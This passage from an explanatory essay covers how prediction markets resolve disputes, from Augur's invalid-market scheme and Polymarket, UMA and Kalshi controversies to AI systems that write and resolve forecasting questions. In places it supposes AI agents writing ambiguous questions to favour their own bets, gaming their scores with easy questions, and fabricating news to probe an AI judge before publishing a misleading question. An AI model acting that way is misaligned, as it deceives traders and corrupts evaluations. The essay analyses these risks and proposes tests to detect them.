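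Fixing the bug would not have been enough. Binance pointed out that the author's profit grew with the size of the market but the bond did not. If a market has three outcomes and the obvious one sells for 0.6, an author who puts 100 ether into full sets and sells that outcome makes about 27 ether from an invalid ruling. The white paper for version 2 sets the minimum bond at 0.01 ether, which the author would recover with about 0.04 ether's worth of sets.

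The white paper's formula also raises the bond slowly. It adjusts the bond once a week, with a target of 1% of markets being invalid. If every market that finished in the previous week was invalid, the bond doubles. If a tenth were, it rises by 9%, and at that pace it would take about 91 weeks to grow from 0.01 to 27 ether. The formula counts markets rather than money, so one large, deliberately ambiguous market among several hundred honest ones would not raise the bond. Every author would also have to post any larger bond, including honest authors with small markets.

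A bond alone would deter this scheme only if it exceeded the profit the author could make in that market. But the author posts the bond before trading starts, when nobody knows how big the market will become. A platform could require a larger bond as bets accumulate, but that would make popular questions expensive to host.

### Betting on invalidity

Version 2 was due in the summer of 2019 and arrived in July 2020, as reported in The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020). The main change for this problem was that people could now buy and sell "Invalid" as an outcome. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, if REP holders rule a market invalid, each Invalid share pays one DAI, a token meant to hold its value at one dollar, and all other shares pay nothing.

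A trader who spots a contradiction can now buy Invalid, which raises its price and alerts other traders. In Augur's own example, quoted in The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019), steady offers to buy Invalid above 0.2 suggest a risk of more than 20% that the market will resolve as Invalid. A full set of shares, one for each outcome including Invalid, is always worth one DAI, so when Invalid trades at 0.4, the other outcomes together should cost no more than about 0.6. The market's author can then no longer sell shares in the obvious outcome at 0.9 to anyone who looks at the prices. A cautious buyer can also buy some Invalid shares as insurance.

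If nobody notices the flaw, however, the author does better under the new rule. An author who buys a full set, sells the obvious outcome at *s* and keeps the rest makes *s* if the market is ruled invalid, compared with *s* − 1/*N* under the old rule. At a price of 0.6 with three valid outcomes, the chance of an invalid ruling that the author needs to break even falls from 60% to 40%. If the market is ruled invalid, whoever bought the obvious outcome loses the whole stake instead of a little under half.

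Krug expected software to catch such authors, because they would have to keep bidding for Invalid and a filter could flag the market. But an author who buys full sets and sells the other shares ends up holding Invalid without bidding for it. The filter therefore depends on other people to read the rules and bid. The FAQ also lists many technical grounds for invalidity, such as naming a source in the details but not in the question. These rules encourage careful drafting, but each gives a dishonest author another way to make a market invalid on purpose. Augur said plainly that the risk remained.

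### What the scheme needed

The scheme depended on a platform that let anyone write a real-money market without review and then trade in it. Few large platforms do that now. Kalshi and Polymarket usually write their own questions, though Polymarket may let users write them too, and Manifold uses play money.

The author's profit also depended on an invalid ruling paying people something other than what they had staked. Manifold removes that profit by refunding stakes, but an author who resolves the market can still choose a strained reading, as the House author tried to do.

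Buyers also had to overlook the mismatch. People still trade on a headline without reading the rules, and disputes about such rules continue on the large exchanges. No simple check exists for a vague phrase, but the flaw in the ether market is easy to prevent. A program can compare the closing time with the date in the text, and Binance suggested forcing market authors to set the close a fixed period after the event. An AI agent could compare the dates before every trade, or use the comparison to find contradictions that most buyers will miss.

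Finally, the penalty had to be smaller than the gain, and this remains a problem on platforms where token holders vote on disputed answers. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the voting system Polymarket uses does not tie its penalties to what someone could gain from a false ruling in a given market. The paper proposes estimating that gain from the money at stake and requiring voters to put at least as much at risk. This addresses the weakness of Augur's fixed bond, but it applies to voters rather than to the people who write the markets. It also punishes votes that are objectively wrong, and a market whose text names two different moments may have no objectively right answer.

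## Disputes over what a market's rules mean

One person seems to have written contradictions into Augur markets on purpose. Disputes on today's large exchanges usually start unintentionally, when something happens that an apparently clear phrase doesn't quite cover. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes a Canadian trader, Garrick Wilhelm, who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. By then people had bet millions of dollars on the answer.

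### How Polymarket and Kalshi reach a decision

Polymarket describes these steps for most of its markets:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A challenge opens a second round with a new proposal, which traders can also challenge.
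4. After a second challenge, holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token from a separate project, decide the outcome. They debate for 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord and then vote for about 48 hours.

A market that reaches a vote takes four to six days to resolve, and people can keep trading in it during that time. Each token carries one vote. As on Augur, voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so a voter who reads the rule as YES but expects most others to vote NO can expect to lose tokens by voting YES. For contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a set period, Polymarket instead uses a program that settles them from a price feed.

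Kalshi's own staff decide its disputes. The company says it tries to prevent them by writing contracts that provide for "all possible event scenarios" (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Polymarket's newer platform for American customers doesn't use UMA either, but its international platform, where most Polymarket trading takes place, does.

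### A suit and a halftime show

In 2025 people on Polymarket bet on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Ukraine's president had dressed in military style since Russia's invasion in 2022. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, without a tie, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Polymarket's rule used a consensus of credible reporting as the source, but didn't define "suit" or specify how many outlets had to agree. UMA's voters chose NO.

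The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts the trading volume in the suit market at $237 million. Volume includes every trade of the same share, so the amount people stood to win or lose on the ruling was smaller, here and in the other disputes below.

Polymarket and Kalshi took bets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe compared how the two companies responded. Polymarket's market, with more than $10 million in volume, resolved YES on the grounds that her live presence was a performance under its rules.

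Kalshi's market had a volume of $47.3 million and a more detailed rule. Its rulebook excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", which seems to point to NO. But Kalshi thought it unclear whether she had sung, and invoked a clause that lets it settle a contract at its discretion when the rules don't resolve an ambiguity. It froze trading and paid everyone the last traded price, 26 cents for a YES share and 74 cents for a NO share. A trader who had backed YES complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

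A dishonest author would usually gain less under Kalshi's split than under Augur's rule, which paid the same amount on every share. Under Kalshi's split, someone who has sold the obvious outcome gains only the difference between the sale price and the last traded price. They would still profit from a trap in the wording if other traders noticed it before the freeze and the price fell. Someone who could push the last price would also profit from the trap.

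Kalshi's longer definition didn't prevent the dispute, because it covered guests who only dance but not cases where it was unclear whether a guest was singing.

### A bitcoin sale disclosed a day late

The software company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds a large reserve of bitcoin and had sold none since 2022. Polymarket ran markets on whether it would sell any by various dates. Each market resolved YES if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The main sources for resolving the markets were information from the company and blockchain data, with credible reporting as a secondary source.

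On 1 June 2026, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The market with a 31 May deadline was still open, and Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the price of YES rose to 81 cents within hours. Polymarket then added a note to the rules saying "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify," and the price fell to almost nothing.

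Traders challenged two proposals to resolve the market as NO, which sent it to a vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed NO. Estimates of the trading volume range from $60 million to $175 million. One trader, who goes by willo2, says he lost $500,000. Another, who had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 YES shares, sent Polymarket a legal notice.

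There is a case for Polymarket's reading. If a sale could count whenever it was discovered, nobody could safely pay the NO side at the deadline, because evidence of an earlier sale might appear months later. The sale also counted in the markets with later deadlines, 30 June and 31 December, which resolved YES without a dispute.

The case against the clarification is stronger. The original rule set a deadline for the sale but not for its confirmation. The deadline fell on a Sunday and Strategy filed the next day, so waiting for confirmation would have caused little delay. Polymarket tells users that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question", yet this one turned a bet on when Strategy would sell into a bet on when the public would find out. If Polymarket had meant the second from the start, it could have said so in a sentence before trading began.

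Someone who knew the text of Polymarket's note shortly before it appeared could have bought NO shares for about 19 cents and collected a dollar on each. willo2 suspected that insiders had done something like this, but Cross's report contains no evidence of it. An AI agent that clarifies a market in which it holds shares, as Terminator2 did, always has this advance knowledge.

Polymarket also changed the course of a $12 million market on whether President Trump would talk to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, and he answered, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one in March. According to Devor, a voter with about 10% of the UMA vote announced on Discord that they were voting YES, and the price of YES rose as high as 96.5 cents without any new reports of a call. Polymarket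 then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved NO.

In this case Polymarket's clarification gave its own view of the evidence, which is the voters' job, rather than adding a new condition. Anyone who can move a price as far as the large voter did by announcing a vote could buy shares first, make the announcement and then sell, whatever the final result. Devor doesn't report that this voter did so.

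### The Iran peace deal and later disputes

A still larger dispute followed in mid-June, over a series of markets on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by different deadlines. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), the main condition was that the agreement had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements did not count.

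The two governments then announced a memorandum of understanding that fitted both descriptions. According to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*, it declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The market with a 15 June deadline, which reached $177 million in volume, raised a second problem because it required an official signing or public announcements by both governments that they had signed. Trump signed in front of cameras on 17 June, two days after the deadline. Supporters of YES pointed to earlier statements from both sides that the deal was complete, while opponents said neither statement met the condition.

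UMA's voters chose YES. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, found that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power and that all seven voted YES. He also linked at least three wallets that voted YES to bets on YES. But The Block reported during the voting that more than 99% of the voting power was behind YES, so nearly all the smaller voters agreed with the seven. The totals don't show whether they found the YES reading more convincing or followed the large holders to avoid a penalty. In July, a group of losing bettors threatened to sue.

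Disputes have continued since. In early December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) described a market on whether bitcoin would move out of wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the cryptocurrency's unidentified inventor. Traders had challenged two proposals to resolve it YES. Polymarket had avoided having to decide who Satoshi is by counting only wallets that Arkham, a blockchain analytics company, labels as Satoshi's. A transaction stops counting if Arkham removes the label. This rule is precise, but it lets a private company change which events count while people are trading.

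### How common disputes are, and who votes

Osipovich and Kessler, writing for the Wall Street Journal, counted more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket bets in 2026 by mid-May. That was already more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova's (2026) summary of the Journal's findings, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Bloomberg's figures, reported in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, show nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over the year to May 2026. In April, UMA's voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

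Polymarket replied to Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. That is compatible with 2,000 contracts reaching a vote if Polymarket ran about 950,000 markets in the year. A contract on bitcoin's price that restarts every five minutes produces 288 markets a day, or more than 100,000 a year, and these seldom need interpretation. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a market on a war or a peace deal. The contracts that reached a vote in April averaged more than $4 million each in volume.

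The number of disputes is also a poor measure of bad drafting. An ambiguous rule causes no trouble if events are clear-cut, and a trader about to lose $100,000 has good reason to risk a $750 bond challenging a clear outcome. The people who complain in the press have mostly lost money, which gives them a motive to find fault, though they may still be right.

The news organisations also investigated the voters. The Journal found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly 20% of disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Devor, writing for Barron's, examined a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), voters had live bets on the market in question, and these voters always voted for the side they had bet on. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two newsrooms' figures.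 They probably matched wallets to accounts in different ways or studied different periods.

The match between bets and votes suggests misconduct, but it could also be innocent, because someone who sincerely reads a rule as YES will buy YES and then vote YES. DL News found that prominent members of one Polymarket chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost on them. That record could come from skill at reading rules or from influence over the vote. One member, who ranked among the top ten winners in seven disputed markets, denied any wrongdoing.

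A voter with a bet has to weigh two things. Suppose voting for their own side raises its chance of winning by *d*, their bet is worth *V* more if that side wins, and the vote adds *L* to the penalty they can expect. They gain by voting for their own side, whatever they think of the rule, when

*dV* > *L*.

A vote that shifts the outcome's chances by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to someone with a $100,000 bet. Polymarket's defence concerns *L*. It argues that the penalty for incorrect votes deters people from voting against a verifiable outcome. But the penalty falls on voters who end up in the minority, and a dispute over meaning may have no verifiable outcome. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, addressed *d* when he told Devor that the votes of people with bets were too small to have changed the result. This is a fair answer for small holders, but it is less reassuring for large ones, who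 can influence others by announcing their vote.

A few large holders have much of the voting power. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of it in most disputes. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all the UMA tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years. Cross quotes Bloomberg's finding that the nine had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". One person can own several wallets, so the number of people could be even smaller. However much money depends on their decision, voters as a group can lose no more than the total value of all UMA tokens, which was about $46 million in May 2026.

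Some voters openly defend having a stake in the contracts they vote on. UMA.rocks, a group that pools voting power, removed a member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People seldom study a market's rules closely unless they have money in it, but an exchange could pay people to do so and forbid them to trade.

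Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and promised improvements. The company that was working on a replacement told Bloomberg in spring 2026 that the project was "on pause".

### Writing, clarifying and applying the rule

Most of this coverage is about the people who vote on how a market's rule applies to what happened. The market's meaning also depends on who writes the rule and who, if anyone, clarifies it during trading.

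| Power | Manifold | Polymarket (international) | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The market's creator | Polymarket | Kalshi |
| Clarifying it during trading | The creator | Polymarket | Kalshi |
| Applying it | The creator, subject to moderators | UMA's voters, if traders challenge two proposals | Kalshi's staff |

The voters mattered much less in the Strategy market than in the suit market, where people argued about how voters had applied an undefined word. Their 98.6% majority for NO came after Polymarket had told them in a note that late confirmation didn't qualify, so we can't tell from it how they would have read the original text. willo2 thought they might have chosen YES. Replacing UMA's voters with honest experts or an AI model would not have helped the losing side if the replacements had also followed the note.

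The software doesn't force voters to follow a clarification. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), which reviewed new contracts linking Polymarket to UMA, the system stores clarifications in a permanent log and leaves the registered rules unchanged. But Polymarket asks voters to take clarifications into account, and each voter wants to vote with the majority. When Polymarket publishes a clarification, voters can expect one another to follow it. This probably explains why so many voters changed sides in the Trump–Xi market.

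Polymarket also has ways to resolve a market without the vote. The Defiant reported that the company can't override UMA's decision, but OpenZeppelin describes a separate way for Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator to set a result, which would be the only way to resolve a market if UMA's process got stuck. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit*, which reviewed the contracts for markets with several linked questions, found that only approved accounts can create such markets and that these accounts can resolve them in an emergency.

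Polymarket can also compensate traders. It once refunded them after saying that UMA "got this resolution wrong". But it refused refunds when a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved YES, although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes that result to a single large UMA holder. Better wording might not have helped, because the complaint was about how voters applied the rule.

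No evidence has emerged that anyone planted the wording in these disputes. A drafter trying to be clear could easily have written "suit", "perform" or "permanent" without fully defining it. Exact deadlines don't prevent every dispute either. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that a market with more than $115 million in bets stalled in March 2026 because traders disagreed about the timeline of an attack, and so about whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was "out" by 28 February.

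However, a dishonest author could have written the same words. On Augur, a pattern of similar mistakes exposed the author, but readers can't tell from a single vague term on a large exchange why it is there. An agent could deliberately plant an ordinary ambiguity, such as not specifying whether the event or its announcement must happen before the deadline.

### Polymarket's market about itself

In 2025 people bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. That November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether this soft launch met the criteria for going "live", which could mean that some Americans were trading on the platform or that any eligible American could sign up. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the dispute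 went to a vote of UMA holders in early December.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to an agent writing a question about itself. Polymarket hosted the question, set its rule, could clarify what "live" meant, and decided when and how to open the platform. Its staff also knew the launch plans before any trader did. The company had given up only the vote on the answer. Outside voters can stop an author from declaring a false answer, but not from acting to make an answer true. Polymarket could have made the vote unnecessary by opening the platform to everyone before the deadline, which would have satisfied either reading of the rule.

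A company has much weightier reasons than a bet for how it opens a business, and it is normal to test a product on a few customers first. The bet was also between traders, so Polymarket would not have gained from either answer unless it or its staff held shares. An AI agent that bets on whether it will publish a report may have far less to lose either way, so the bet could easily be its main reason to publish or delay. The agent could also leave "publish" undefined and post a draft to a handful of readers, much as Polymarket admitted a handful of testers. Each side would then have a reasonable claim to the money.

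## AI systems that write and resolve forecasting questions

People wrote the disputed rules on Polymarket and Kalshi and argued over what they meant. A language model can now draft a question from a news story, check it for loopholes, and search the web months later to declare the answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does all of this. They work for FutureSearch, which builds AI research and forecasting agents. The agents that wrote the questions had no stake in the answers, so the results give an idea of how well AI writes questions without that incentive.

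### From a news story to a question

The system works in five steps:

1. It starts from an existing text, so that the questions concern real events. The researchers supplied 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500.
2. An agent with web search drafts up to seven rough questions from each text. In earlier trials without search, models invented sources and wrote questions about plans that had already changed, such as a space mission that had slipped to the next year.
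3. Another agent turns each draft into a full question. It defines the terms, sets start and end dates, and names a source that should exist by the deadline. It can also move a numerical threshold to the point where the outcome is least certain.
4. Three more agents grade the question on whether research would improve a forecast, whether the wording is ambiguous and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The system keeps only questions with the top grade on all three. A fourth agent makes a quick forecast to find trivial questions, but there were so few that the researchers left them in.
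5. A program groups similar questions, and a model removes the duplicates.

In late September and early October 2025, the system wrote 14,073 full questions, of which 1,499 remained after checks and the removal of duplicates. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of the year.

An agent that is scored or paid on the questions it writes could set a question's threshold at a level where it knows more than other forecasters, or keep only the draft questions that favor it.

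### How good the questions were

An expert with AI help needed about 13 minutes to resolve each question, so the full set would have taken about 325 hours. The researchers instead gave each question to three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The three disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties.

The expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. The system had answered two questions wrongly and had answered two others that it should have annulled. That puts its accuracy at about 95%.

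The expert would have annulled three of the 100. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. In the other two, the named sources didn't publish the required figures. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the system's questions need annulment, against about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people curate the questions. With only three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus.

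Outside forecasters also rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, considered 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and judged 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but 75.2% of 149 is 112, and the three groups add up to 149 only with that figure.

The researchers then had five models forecast the questions. Some models used research that another model had gathered.

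| Forecasting model | Model that did the research | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

About 29% of the questions resolved YES, so a forecaster who predicted 29% every time would have scored about 0.207. All five models did better, and the stronger models generally beat the weaker ones, as they should on a good test.

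The paper calls forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". Forecasters can't easily cheat by looking up answers that don't exist yet, but they could game the measure if they wrote the questions. The researchers noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve NO. An AI system scored on its own questions could write dozens of these and forecast 5% each time.

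An agent can also write questions for its own use without this incentive. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers might help with the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used those results to forecast the main one. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, a gain that is probably real but small. Only the main question counted towards the score, so making the smaller ones easy would not have improved it.

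Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) automatically generated forecasting questions from daily news, then trained language models on them. A slant in such questions could affect both what the models learn and how they rank.

### When one model resolves and forecasts

Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and also got the best forecasting score. It came out after the system had written the questions, so it can't have written them. But a model that forecasts and resolves the same questions may make the same mistake twice. For example, if the question is whether a government will "formalize" a plan, a model that counts a press release as formal will forecast a high chance of YES, then resolve the question YES when it finds a press release. Its forecast will look accurate even if a careful person would have resolved the question NO.

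This can happen without any intent to cheat or any odd reading of words. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini 3 Pro agents tended to trust search snippets and avoid annulment. All five of the system's annulments came from Claude. The Gemini agents also got a question about American sanctions wrong because they found no reports of new sanctions and concluded there had been none. A resolver that treats missing reports as evidence that nothing happened rewards forecasters who lean towards NO on obscure questions.

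The researchers acknowledge that different models can fail on the same questions, which voting among resolvers won't fix. They don't report a test of whether the resolver's errors helped the forecaster that used the same model. The effect is easy to calculate, though. Suppose a forecaster puts probability *w* on an answer that is wrong but that the resolver declares correct. Its Brier score on that question is (1 − *w*)² when it should have been *w*², an improvement of 2*w* − 1. If the resolver gets a share *e* of questions wrong, forecaster A's lead over forecaster B grows by

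2*e*(*w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ),

where *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the average probabilities that A and B gave to the wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 0.015. The expert found a wrong YES or NO in 2% of the sample. At that rate, shared error could explain the whole lead only if Gemini 3 Pro had given the wrong answers a probability about 37 percentage points higher than GPT-5 did. That seems unlikely, especially since both worked from the same research. If the true error rate were 7%, which a sample of 100 can't quite rule out, a difference of 11 points would be enough. The two older Gemini models came last, so the resolver can't have favoured the whole Gemini family by much.

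A direct test would be to have other models and people resolve the same questions, then score every forecaster against each set of answers. If Gemini 3 Pro's lead fell from 0.015 to 0.005 with people as resolvers, about two-thirds of it would have come from the choice of resolver. Checking the 131 disputed questions by hand would take about 28 hours. The researchers would also need to check some questions the Gemini agents agreed on, because a shared misreading can produce unanimous answers.

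The same problem can start with the model that writes the questions. The agent that checked whether questions could be resolved had to judge whether "an agent just like yourself" could resolve them. This check favours wording that similar models find clear, and those models may all miss an ambiguity that a person would notice. The hand-checked sample suggests this didn't happen often here. Researchers could measure the question writer's effect by having several models write questions and checking whether each model forecasts best on the questions it wrote. Similar comparisons on other benchmarks have found self-bias.

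### Olas Predict

Nobody bet money on FutureSearch's questions. Olas Predict is a group of AI agents that write questions, bet on them and resolve them, using cryptocurrency. They work on Omen, a prediction market platform on the Gnosis Chain blockchain. Olas divides the work among four kinds of agent. Market creators open and fund the markets, traders bet, "Mechs" sell research and probability estimates, and closers finalise the outcomes.

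Olas' *The Prediction Agent Economy*, an early account by one of the project's founders, acknowledges that the agents that create markets "don't really have a profit motive" and are more or less programmed to open markets on current events. The founder expected them to eventually run markets for profit, and suggested that they could learn which kinds earned the most in trading fees.

The creators' software already allowed for such fees. Valory's *Market creator*, the developer's guide to that software, lists a default fee of 2% for whoever funds a market, normally the creator. As on Manifold, though, the creator can lose some of the money it puts in. The guide also says that the software uses GPT-4 to generate questions based on recent headlines, people approve or reject them, and the software opens a market from the approved list.

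Separate agents can still share a source of error. Traders buy forecasts from Mechs, and closers buy the final answers from them. If both use the same model, a closer may confirm the misreading that a trader bet on. One person could also run a creator and a trader under different addresses, and others might not know.

Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) is a newer agent that resolves Omen markets. It asks a Mech for the answer and posts it with a deposit of 0.01 xDAI, a token meant to be worth a dollar. If someone else posts an answer that differs from the Mech's, the agent can challenge it. Each challenge doubles the deposit, and the agent's default limit is 0.04 xDAI, so a person willing to risk eight cents could outbid it. An automatic resolver offers little protection if overruling it costs less than the bet is worth. The operator can raise the limit, and Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents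 in Prediction Markets* notes that Omen can also use Kleros, a service that recruits people to settle disputes.

Olas Predict is a working system in which agents bet real money, though probably not much. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) counts 14.3 million transactions between July 2023 and mid-June 2026, with an average of about 375 agents active each day in the final month. The transactions include payments for research and the collection of winnings, and the figures don't show how much was bet. The early account describes rewards for people whose traders were active every day, so the subsidy probably explains some of the activity. By comparison, Dune's *Prediction Markets* puts trading on the major platforms at more than $13 billion in November 2025.

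Olas agents also bet on Polymarket, where they don't write the questions. Olas (2026) reported nearly 14,700 trades there, across 1,750 markets, by early April.

### Prototypes that combine the roles

Several demonstrations give one agent or model more of the roles. HackQuest's *Predikt Oracle* describes a hackathon project that lets an AI agent open a market, set its starting price, earn 1% of every purchase and declare the outcome. An AI tool suggests an outcome, which the agent can accept with a single command. The site displays a Brier score for each agent. An agent could improve its score by writing easy questions and trading on them, unless the site prevents this.

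In Chainlink's *AgentBet*, a program prompts Google's Gemini for new questions every six hours. Gemini also recommends bets to the trading agents, and after the deadline it searches the web and settles the market. The same model's mistakes can therefore affect every stage, although the developers present the design as a way to avoid human bias. ETHGlobal's *AgentMarket* describes a prototype that separates these roles. The agent that creates a market stakes tokens on it, others bet, and a third group votes on the outcome.

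| System | Author | Resolver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olas Predict | Creator agents, with human approval in an earlier version | Closer agents, using answers bought from Mechs | In use with real money, amounts unclear |
| Predikt Oracle | Any agent, for a 1% fee | The same agent | Hackathon demonstration |
| AgentBet | Gemini | Gemini | Demonstration on a test network |
| AgentMarket | A creator agent | A vote of other agents | Demonstration on a test network |

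These demonstrations show that developers can easily combine the roles. But tokens on a test network have no cash value, so the demonstrations can't show how an agent would behave with large sums at stake.

No one appears to have measured an AI author writing questions to favour its own position. Terminator2's clarification of its market worked against its own bet, so that market is not an example. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes markets where AI agents would help decide which scientific ideas to test, and warns that groups of agents could act together to raise an idea's priority. The warning is not based on an observed case.

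To test for this behaviour directly, researchers could randomly give each agent a YES position, a NO position or no position, and then have it write a question on an assigned topic. People who didn't know the agent's position would price the question and later resolve it. If questions from agents holding YES resolved YES more often than the prices implied, and questions from agents holding NO resolved YES less often, the positions would have affected the writing.

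### How accurately AI models resolve markets

Even an honest author may prefer an AI resolver, because it is quick and cheap and doesn't hold shares. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether three models resolve markets better than one, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. Each model received the same web pages, published no later than a day after the market resolved, and Kalshi's decision counted as the correct answer. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B, and a third that is GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's text but GPT-4o in its tables.

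| How the models reached an answer | Questions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 1,189 | 82.42% |
| Majority of three | 1,189 | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 1,189 | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models read one another's arguments | 1,189 | 76.11% |
| Only where all three agreed | 978 | 88.34% |
| Only where all three agreed with high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |

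The weighted vote beat the best single model by about 12 questions, which could be luck. The models were often wrong on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time.

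Kota blames the poor result after debate on confidently wrong models that persuaded the others, but the thesis's own counts don't support this. Models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of about seven percentage points. The models must already have been less accurate before they saw each other's arguments, perhaps because the debate used different prompts. If so, the choice of prompt matters more than the choice between one model and three.

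Accuracy also depended on the topic. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. One common mistake was to answer NO when the evidence was incomplete. For example, all three models answered NO to a market question on whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level, after the search had returned only old forecasts. The index did pass that level. The Gemini agents made the same kind of mistake on the sanctions question.

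Other resolvers have done better on some markets. Kota cites a study by Chainlink Labs in which a single model correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket markets, including 99.7% of those on sports. UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, also has an AI resolver. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one part of the thesis and 78% in another. The resolver can return "too early to tell", which avoids some false NOs, and it compares its answers with live Polymarket prices. This comparison probably catches some errors, but it might also let a trader who can move the price influence the resolver.

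All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is harder to predict whether their remaining mistakes would overlap less.

### Choosing the judge in advance

In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes settling contracts with an AI model chosen before trading begins. Whoever creates a contract would record the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on a blockchain, where traders could inspect them before betting and nobody could alter them. When the contract ended, the model would run the prompt, and its answer would determine who got paid.

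This would prevent some of the problems on the large exchanges. Nobody could add a new condition after an event, as Polymarket did in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale. The model would hold no shares and couldn't be bribed. Hall accepts that someone could still plant false reports in the sources it consults, or try to corrupt its training data long before the contract begins. He also accepts that it would make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them if the model is predictable.

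An AI author can learn the AI judge's habits before publishing a question. It can write several versions, invent news reports for each likely outcome and run the judge on all of them. It can then publish the version that the judge reads differently from most people, and bet on the judge's reading. An author can't test a human committee's decision in advance this way.

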